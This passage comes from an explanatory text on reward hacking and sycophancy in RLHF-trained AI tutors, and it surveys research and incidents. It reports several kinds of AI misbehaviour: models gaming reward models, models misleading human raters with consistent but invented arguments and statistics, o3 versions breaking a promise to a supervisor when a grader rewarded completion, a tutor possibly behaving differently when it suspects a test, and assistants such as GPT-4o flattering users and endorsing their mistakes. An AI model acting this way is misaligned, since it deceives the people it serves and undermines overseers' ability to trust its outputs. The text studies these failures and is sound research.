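In this example, choosing from more replies only enlarges an effect that is already visible with four, so a developer who tested a few replies would know whether to continue. Real reward models are less predictable because selection can help at first and do harm later.

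### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human raters would have required a huge number of judgements at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's replies had improved.

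The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}N, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

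The constants α and β differ between experiments, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. α describes the early improvement, and β describes the damage that builds up later. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The worked example explains part of the curve. If a proxy's errors are independent of quality and everything is normally distributed, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for errors, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data, and use length as an example. Among ordinary replies, longer ones may be better, so the proxy gives them higher scores. The policy then writes replies far longer than any in the comparisons.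 At those lengths, extra length no longer helps, but the proxy still rewards it.

Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to a higher peak in true reward and a smaller decline after it. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but it over-optimised by about the same amount.

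### What later work added

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

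Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. The greatest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the data cannot support further optimisation, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors instead.

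Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on proxies trained with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In these tests they selected or reweighted existing replies, and they have not yet checked the rule with human raters or a policy in training.

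### Length, style and confidence

The gold-and-proxy experiments show how much quality is lost but do little to identify which errors a policy can exploit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in five reward models, including three from the Skywork family, which predicted people's choices so well.

Researchers tested for length bias by having a language model stretch correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model should prefer a correct solution to a wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest of the five reward models tested favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A policy trained with such a model might cut steps that a beginner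 needs.

Confident wording also affected the scores. When the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with doubt. Training a tutor on these scores would reward it for sounding certain about the cause of a student's mistake, even when it had only guessed.

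The scores also depended slightly on whether a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Formatting, a common cause of disagreement among raters, may be part of these models' style, but Fein and colleagues did not measure it separately.

A bias in a reward model becomes reward hacking only when a policy exploits it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that policies trained against one reward model invented specific details that the reward model could not verify, while policies trained against another deflected. A developer who has removed one known exploit therefore cannot assume that the next reward model will have the same weakness.

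### When raters approve more wrong answers

People can easily catch an exploit that looks absurd. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the more worrying possibility that the trained model would also fool human raters. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right. Most of the 35 people who rated answers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

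RLHF hardly improved correctness, but it raised approval in all three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
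| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent, and some included convincing but invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

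The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Neither the language model nor the reward model could work out which answers were correct, so training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the arguments.

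Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two settings. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

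The work of Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about what can happen when the reward cannot distinguish a good reply from a merely persuasive one. Tutoring may be such a case, because a reward model has as little information about the student as these reward models had about the passages.

### When a model's behaviour depends on its grader

A policy can exploit a reward without representing the reward or the raters. For example, it can learn to write long replies just because long replies were often rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different tendency called reward-seeking, which is the extent to which a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

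They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

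A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to follow the grader also grew in tests of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, though more clearly in some tasks than in others.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such a tendency, because the two copies differed only in what the documents said. But the grader was a program that scored code, and the models were unreleased versions without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also caution that reward-seeking can depend on the setting, so a model may seek reward when programming but not in conversation. Nobody has shown that a preference-trained tutor seeks reward in this way. If one did, it might ask careful questions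 when a conversation looked like a test of its teaching and hand out solutions the rest of the time.

### What hacking could look like in a tutor

The student who solved 2(x + 3) = 14 and got 5.5 could receive several kinds of reply that score well and teach little. One is a complete explanation that puts each step under its own heading, substitutes x = 4 back into the equation as a check, and ends with the rule about brackets in bold. It is correct, but the student only has to read it. That may be enough for a beginner, but a policy that has learned to write this way would also do it for students who could have found the mistake themselves.

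Another is unearned praise. A tutor might call the student's reasoning excellent before correcting it, whatever the student wrote. This differs from sycophancy about the answer, because the tutor may still point out that 5.5 is wrong. But a student who is praised after every attempt can't use the praise to tell which parts of the work were sound.

If the reward favours questions over solutions, a model could instead exploit it by phrasing a step of the solution as a question. "The 2 multiplies both the x and the 3, doesn't it?" looks like a guiding question, but the student can answer yes without thinking about brackets. An automatic check for the final answer would not flag it.

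All three are conjectures about what training would produce, although the Harvard students' preference for a smooth lecture suggests that raters could reward the first. No experiment has optimised a tutor increasingly hard against teachers' or students' preferences and measured at each stage what students can do alone.

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a tutor, with an LLM judge scoring each conversation on 14 features of good teaching. With simulated students, the program scored 0.694 and the tutor's usual instructions 0.647. With 359 Dutch high-school students, the scores were 0.565 and 0.569. The loss of the advantage could reflect reward hacking, but there are other possible explanations. Real students behave differently from simulated ones, and the version tested with them had trained for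 only 2,000 steps in simulation, compared with 16,000 for the version in the first test.

If a model learned to hack a teaching score, evaluators could easily miss it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the student or the task. A model can also exploit rewards based on later results, for example by leaking answers.

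### What the remedies can fix

The usual remedies either limit how far a policy can exploit the reward model or make the reward model harder to exploit. The KL penalty limits exploitation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Policies that had moved the same distance from their starting point scored no higher when trained with the penalty, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

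Stopping early leaves the policy better than it started only if training improved it at first. In the worked example with a correlation of −0.5, choosing among 4 replies instead of 16 reduces the loss from 0.33 to 0.19, but choosing at random avoids the loss entirely. Developers also need to know when to stop. New ratings can show when approval peaks, but students' learning may have peaked much earlier.

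Another approach, proposed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Developers can average the scores or use the lowest. Suppose the polish in the independent case is really each reward model's own random error. Averaging four models then halves the error's standard deviation to 1.5, and the gain in learning value from the best of 16 rises from 0.56 to 0.98. But if all four models learned to reward polish from the same raters, averaging changes nothing. In the experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, combining reward models from different families lowered the judged quality of replies, as did penalising length.

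To address the problem of unfamiliar replies, developers can have raters compare replies from the latest policy, retrain the reward model on these comparisons, and then resume optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models and a gold model in place of raters. Keeping all the old comparisons alongside the new ones worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

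Developers can also correct a known bias directly. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to the length of a reply and removed it. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the link between length and score almost disappeared. The same technique reduced the bias against expressing doubt. It is unlikely to remove the preference for particular models' styles, because that preference is too closely tied to the content of the replies.

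Occasional checks against a more reliable measure may help with exploits that nobody has identified. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compares ways to use a limited budget for such audits. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent audits with mild penalties improved the judged quality of replies, while rare audits with severe penalties had almost no effect. A useful audit of a tutor would have to include work that students do without help, because another judge of the conversation might share the reward model's errors.

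Apart from such an audit, these remedies reduce $e$, the reward model's error, but not $b$, the raters' error about learning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not cover labels that differ from what people really want. If raters sincerely prefer polished explanations that teach less, a larger reward model will predict that preference more accurately, and new judgements will confirm it. In the worked example with a correlation of −0.5, a reward model that predicted such raters perfectly would still choose a reply with a learning value 0.33 below average.

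## Why preference-trained tutors agree with students' mistakes

A student who concludes that x = 5.5 solves 2(x + 3) = 14 would usually like to be told the answer is right. Reply C praises the clear working and accepts the wrong answer. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In the earlier example, 80% of raters preferred the guiding question to Reply C, and training almost eliminated Reply C. Preference training can therefore make a tutor more or less sycophantic, depending on how the reward model scores replies that agree with a mistake.

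### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition from the ideal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty. Let $a(x, y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ agrees with the student's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[a] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[a] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(a,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

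(Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small one here.)

Here $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ideal policy's multiplier for each reply. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies get larger multipliers, on average, than correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common in exactly that case. Write $p$ for the share of the reference model's replies that agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average multipliers of agreeing and correcting replies. The change is then

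$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

In the equation example at β = 1, the reference model writes Reply C 20% of the time. Reply C's multiplier is 0.25, while the multipliers for the other two replies average 1.5. According to the formula, Reply C's probability falls by 16 percentage points, to 4%.

Now suppose that raters often miss a certain mistake, and that 60% of them prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The table shows how often the ideal policy would agree with the mistake.

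| Reference model agrees | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.2 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes, so training barely shifts $p$ (bottom row). But if developers optimise hard, the model has to be very confident, because one that agrees 1% of the time before training can agree 37% of the time afterwards. A tutor is therefore safest on material where it almost never makes the student's mistake itself.

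When optimisation is weak, only average rewards matter, so the model agrees more often if agreeing replies have the higher average. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the best 5% score 3. A model that starts by agreeing half the time would agree 58% of the time at β = 1, but only 26% of the time under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.5. If a few agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, stronger optimisation could instead increase agreement.

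### How raters' choices become a reward for agreement

Optimisation amplifies a reward for agreement but does not create it. To trace the reward back to raters, Shapira and colleagues examine pairs of replies in which one agrees and the other corrects. They take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing reply in each pair, then average over pairs the reference model would write. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction. If the fit is imperfect, agreement still earns more reward as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

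Agreeing replies can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still receive a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies each win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are so gushing that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections because the formula that converts win rates into rewards gives the gushing replies a very low score.

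This bias is toward whatever the user believes, so balancing the opinions in the training data does not cancel it. A rater who likes to see students encouraged may favour the reply "you're right" whether the student answered 4 or 5.5.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a bias. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, and the researchers conjecture that training on such judgements produces more sycophantic models. Nobody has tested this, but it should worry anyone who plans to train a tutor on students' own ratings, because a student who believes the answer is 5.5 has little reason to reject Reply C.

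### Tests of the mechanism and a possible correction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's doubtful belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and suggests that it does. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the replies.

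Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The largest reward model, with about 7 billion parameters, did no better than one with 0.4 billion. As predicted, choosing from more replies in best-of-N selection made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others. A model also agreed more often after PPO training than before it.

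The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. Instructions to support the user may produce a warmer or more assertive style, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. At least one question, which asks for the model's favourite colour, has no wrong answer. Companies also use much larger reward models than these.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

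$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the example where 60% of raters favour agreement, the penalty λ is 0.41, which cancels the advantage agreement got from those raters. Of all policies that agree no more than the reference model does, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a version with one λ for all prompts.

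The penalty only preserves the starting point, so a model that accepted mistakes 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. Developers also need to know when the student is wrong and when a reply agrees. A program can check a student's answer to an equation, but detecting agreement is harder. Reply B neither accepts nor rejects 5.5, and a crude detector might count that as agreement. Training would also teach the model to exploit any errors in the detector. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

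### Whether people really prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). All five gave more positive feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems when users said they liked or had written them. When a user challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

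Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to see whether raters had encouraged this agreement. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply would be chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

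In a second test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, which is encouraging for tutoring. They usually scored above the agreeing reply, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

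Optimising against that reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy during reinforcement learning and reduced others under best-of-N selection. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation must have contributed.

Newer research suggests that raters play an even smaller role. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counting agreement as sycophantic only when it was unwarranted. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right.

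When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias towards agreement therefore depends on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do.

Even sensible raters can produce a sycophantic tutor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when data contains many valid claims, it may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. Many students' answers are correct, and the best reply to those is "yes, that's right." A reward model that cannot check the algebra may learn to reward the "yes" whether or not the answer is correct.

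Developers can introduce a similar bias through an LLM judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the judge was to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO twice, once emphasising the value and once its opposite. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the value produced more unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, by an average of 3 percentage points and by 6 for supportiveness. They had chosen these values because they expected them to cause problems. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. Of the selected values, only mentorship did not raise agreement above a neutral judge's level when emphasised. This result may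 be chance, but it suggests that grading instructions can describe a good teacher without rewarding flattery.

Users' own judgements are more worrying than raters'. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. Some read advice about an imagined dispute, and others discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to use the same AI system again. In the live chats, the agreeable model also left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

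Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, but a tutor has gentler options than disapproval. Homework, unlike a quarrel, also has an answer key, so a student who is told that 5.5 is correct may find out otherwise when the teacher returns the work. Students might therefore come to distrust a flattering tutor, though only after it has done some harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

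The best-known real example of users rewarding agreement is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the update's sycophancy in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

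A small change in how developers weight two rewards can lead a tutor to agree with students' mistakes. Suppose a correction scores 0.5 points higher than an agreeing reply on the main reward, but 1.5 points lower on users' feedback. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, the correction scores 0.1 points higher overall. At 30%, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 points higher, so training pushes the model towards agreeing.

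The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy, and committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

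OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the buttons. It does show that users in a satisfaction trial can approve of behaviour the trial ought to catch. A school that chose a tutor by asking students which one they liked could likewise end up with one that agrees with their mistakes.

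### When a student suggests the wrong answer

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each question appeared once without a hint and four times with a remark from a student, such as "Is it" followed by a right or wrong option. Every model was less accurate after a wrong suggestion and more accurate after a right one.

The accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell by up to 15 percentage points after a wrong suggestion and rose by up to 14.7 after a right one. The best and worst informed students could therefore get answers that differed in accuracy by about 30 points. For GPT-4o the difference was 8 points. GPT-4.1 was swayed more than the older GPT-4o, so size was not the only factor. Arvin also found that in 18.8% of cases GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned, while in only 2.8% it switched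 to some other option.

A tutor that agreed with students' mistakes would help struggling students less than those who needed little help. Companies have often given their smaller models to people who don't pay, which could widen the gap between these students.

Arvin also looked at the probabilities behind GPT-4.1-nano's answers. On one question, the model gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64%. When the student asked about C, B fell to 1% and C rose to 99%. A real student's guess is some evidence about the answer, so an unsure model might reasonably give it a little weight, but not that much. Options that started near 0% or 100% moved far less, which fits the result that a confident model barely shifts.

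The models had to answer with one letter, with no room for reasoning or a guiding question, so the test measures how easily a suggestion sways an answer rather than how a tutor teaches. It also compares only finished models, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from preference training.

### When the student insists

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that tests how tutors respond when a student argues back. It contains 360 misconceptions from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. A student states one, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. Judges score only the second reply.

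The student applies one of three kinds of pressure. The table illustrates each with the bracket mistake and gives the share of replies that endorsed or blurred a misconception.

| Pressure | What the student might write | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon from another context | "In a near-ring, multiplication doesn't always distribute." | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | "My notes say the 2 only multiplies the x." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
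| Feelings | "I've got everything wrong today. Please don't say this is wrong too." | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Across 4,529 usable replies, the tutors gave in 14.1% of the time. The two models had almost identical overall rates, 14.2% and 14.0%, but different weaknesses, so a single score would have hidden what a developer needs to fix. Claude gave in to jargon most often when the student sounded least confident, at 27%, while the student's confidence made little difference for GPT-5.2. The rates also varied by subject, with Claude giving in to jargon in 30% of chemistry dialogues and GPT-5.2 giving in to emotional appeals in 29% of economics dialogues.

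The overall rate depends heavily on who is judging. The same two models also judged the replies, and they disagreed on 11.7% of them. Claude flagged 634 replies as sycophantic, while GPT-5.2 flagged 120 and none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disputed replies and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. Both models had judged only about 110 replies sycophantic, or 2.4% of the total. Kasneci and Kasneci also checked 98 replies on which the models had agreed, and changed 10 from a pass to sycophantic. If that proportion held for all the undisputed replies, the overall rate would rise to about 23%.

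The true figure could be well below or well above 14.1%, depending on how much softening counts as giving in. Independent teachers who did not know the test's purpose would have been better judges than its designers. The comparison between the three kinds of pressure is somewhat more trustworthy because the same standard applied to all of them, though a judge who was strict about reassuring language would still raise the rate for emotional appeals in particular.

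The benchmark also has no version without pressure, so a tutor that gives in might have accepted the mistake anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci did not compare models before and after preference training either. They blame that training partly because of earlier research, including work by Sharma and colleagues.

### Tact, teachers' notes and safety

A tutor that softens a correction may be teaching well. Blunt correction can discourage students, and research on feedback has found that it sometimes lowers performance. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and do not count warmth or caution as failure. They say a tutor fails when it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that it ought to correct. For example, "You've set this out clearly, so let's test 5.5 in the original equation" is kind and still leads the student to the error. The definition is sound but hard to apply, as the judges' disagreements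 show.

Deferring to a teacher can also be right. A student's notes may use a different notation or a simplified model that suits the course, and a tutor that overruled them would cause confusion. Kasneci and Kasneci agree that tutors should follow such conventions, and object only when the tutor accepts a claim that is false in the context of the course. For example, 5.5 is not a solution of 2(x + 3) = 14 under any convention of school algebra. But the student may have copied the notes wrongly, so a good tutor could ask to see the relevant line. The boundary between a convention and an error is less clear in history or economics, where courses differ in what they treat as settled.

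Others would call sycophancy a quality problem that better prompts can fix, and would keep the word "safety" for dangerous outputs. Kasneci and Kasneci reply that students trust tutors and seldom check what tutors tell them, so a false belief may last. This is the weakest of their replies, because they acknowledge that they have not shown lasting harm to learning. But the label has practical consequences, since at OpenAI in April 2025 safety tests could block a release and concerns about the model's personality could not. A developer could let concerns about sycophancy block a release too, without settling whether to call it a safety problem.

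### Newer models and tutors that remember students

Companies have since replaced both models in EduFrameTrap, and they now publish sycophancy results for new releases. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. These tests cover general conversation, so a good score does not guarantee that a model will correct a student who quotes their notes.

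Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from several companies messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Agreement rates ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models, with some Claude models close to zero. All the main developers use some form of preference training, so such training does not make sycophancy unavoidable. On average, the models agreed with 34% of the messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. If tutors behave the same way, they are least likely to correct the students who are most attached to their mistakes.

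When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were invented, and the profiles described personalities and opinions rather than schoolwork, so a record that a student often forgets to multiply out brackets might not increase unwarranted agreement. But tutors need some record of their students to choose between a worked example and a hint, and developers should check whether that record also makes the tutor less likely to correct students' mistakes.

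## Training tutors on teachers' preferences

Ordinary raters may reward complete solutions, smooth explanations and agreement, whether or not these help the student. One way to address this is to keep RLHF but change who judges the replies and by what standard. Google tried this with LearnLM, a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model trained for teaching. *LearnLM* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which raters judge how well each reply follows written instructions on how the model should teach.

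### Why Google left good teaching undefined

Before training the model, Modi and colleagues gathered comments from schools, education companies and government agencies, and held more than 20 interviews. They concluded that no single definition of ideal tutoring could fit every age group, subject, culture and product, because behaviour that suits one setting may be wrong in another. The people who build tutors mostly wanted a model that would follow their instructions, even when a student tried to get round them. Training a separate model for each product would cost too much, and each one would soon fall behind newer general models.

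The team therefore trained LearnLM in "pedagogical instruction following". A teacher or developer writes a system instruction before the conversation starts, and the model should give it priority over anything the student asks for later. Some instructions are strict, such as "do not reveal the answer". Others are matters of degree, such as using a motivating tone, and some set a condition, such as moving to the next topic after three correct answers.

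Teachers' instructions supply some of the context that raters otherwise have to guess. For example, one teacher of the student who solved 2(x + 3) = 14 and got 5.5 might want students to find their own mistakes, while another might want every error corrected in full because the class is revising. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the guiding question under the first instruction and 90% prefer the full solution under the second. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both comparisons, without the instructions, would score the two replies equally. A model trained with the instructions can score the question higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, in the first case and lower by the same amount in the second.

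Optimisation makes a tutor give the majority's preferred response nearly every time. This also matters less here, because a teacher who asks for hints probably wants them that often. But most instructions describe the teacher's plan rather than the student, so the tutor still has to find out, for example, whether the student has ever expanded a bracket.

### How LearnLM learned to follow instructions

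Modi and colleagues added teaching data to each stage of Gemini's training after pretraining:

1. For imitation, they used conversations that each open with a different instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Vague instructions did harm, because a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the tutor's words.
2. For the reward model, they began new conversations with instructions of the same kind. Raters labelled the model's replies by how closely they followed the instruction.
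3. For reinforcement learning, the policy wrote replies to further prompts, and the reward model scored them.

Google mixed these examples with Gemini's ordinary training data at every stage. Google's previous tutor had received its extra training only after ordinary training finished. Mixing the two helps a model keep its reasoning, accuracy and safety while it learns to teach. The instructions make this mixture workable because, without them, the model would be rewarded for asking guiding questions in some examples and for answering directly in others, with nothing to explain the difference.

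Imitation improved the model's instruction following somewhat, and reinforcement learning improved it much more, though Modi and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. They explain that preference judgements capture subtle differences in how a tutor interprets an instruction over a long conversation. For example, "What does the 2 in front of the bracket multiply?" and "The 2 multiplies both terms, doesn't it?" both avoid revealing that x = 4, but a rater can mark the first as better.

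The paper does not specify whether the raters who supplied these judgements were teachers. Experienced tutors did carry out the evaluation.

### What the experts preferred

Modi and colleagues wrote 49 scenarios with different subjects, goals and kinds of student. In one, a student wants a quick fix for a Python program that miscounts the letters in a sentence, but the tutor is instructed to guide the student without giving away the code. People with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors played the students. Each played a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with another model, without knowing which was which. A second group with similar qualifications then read the conversations and compared the two tutors.

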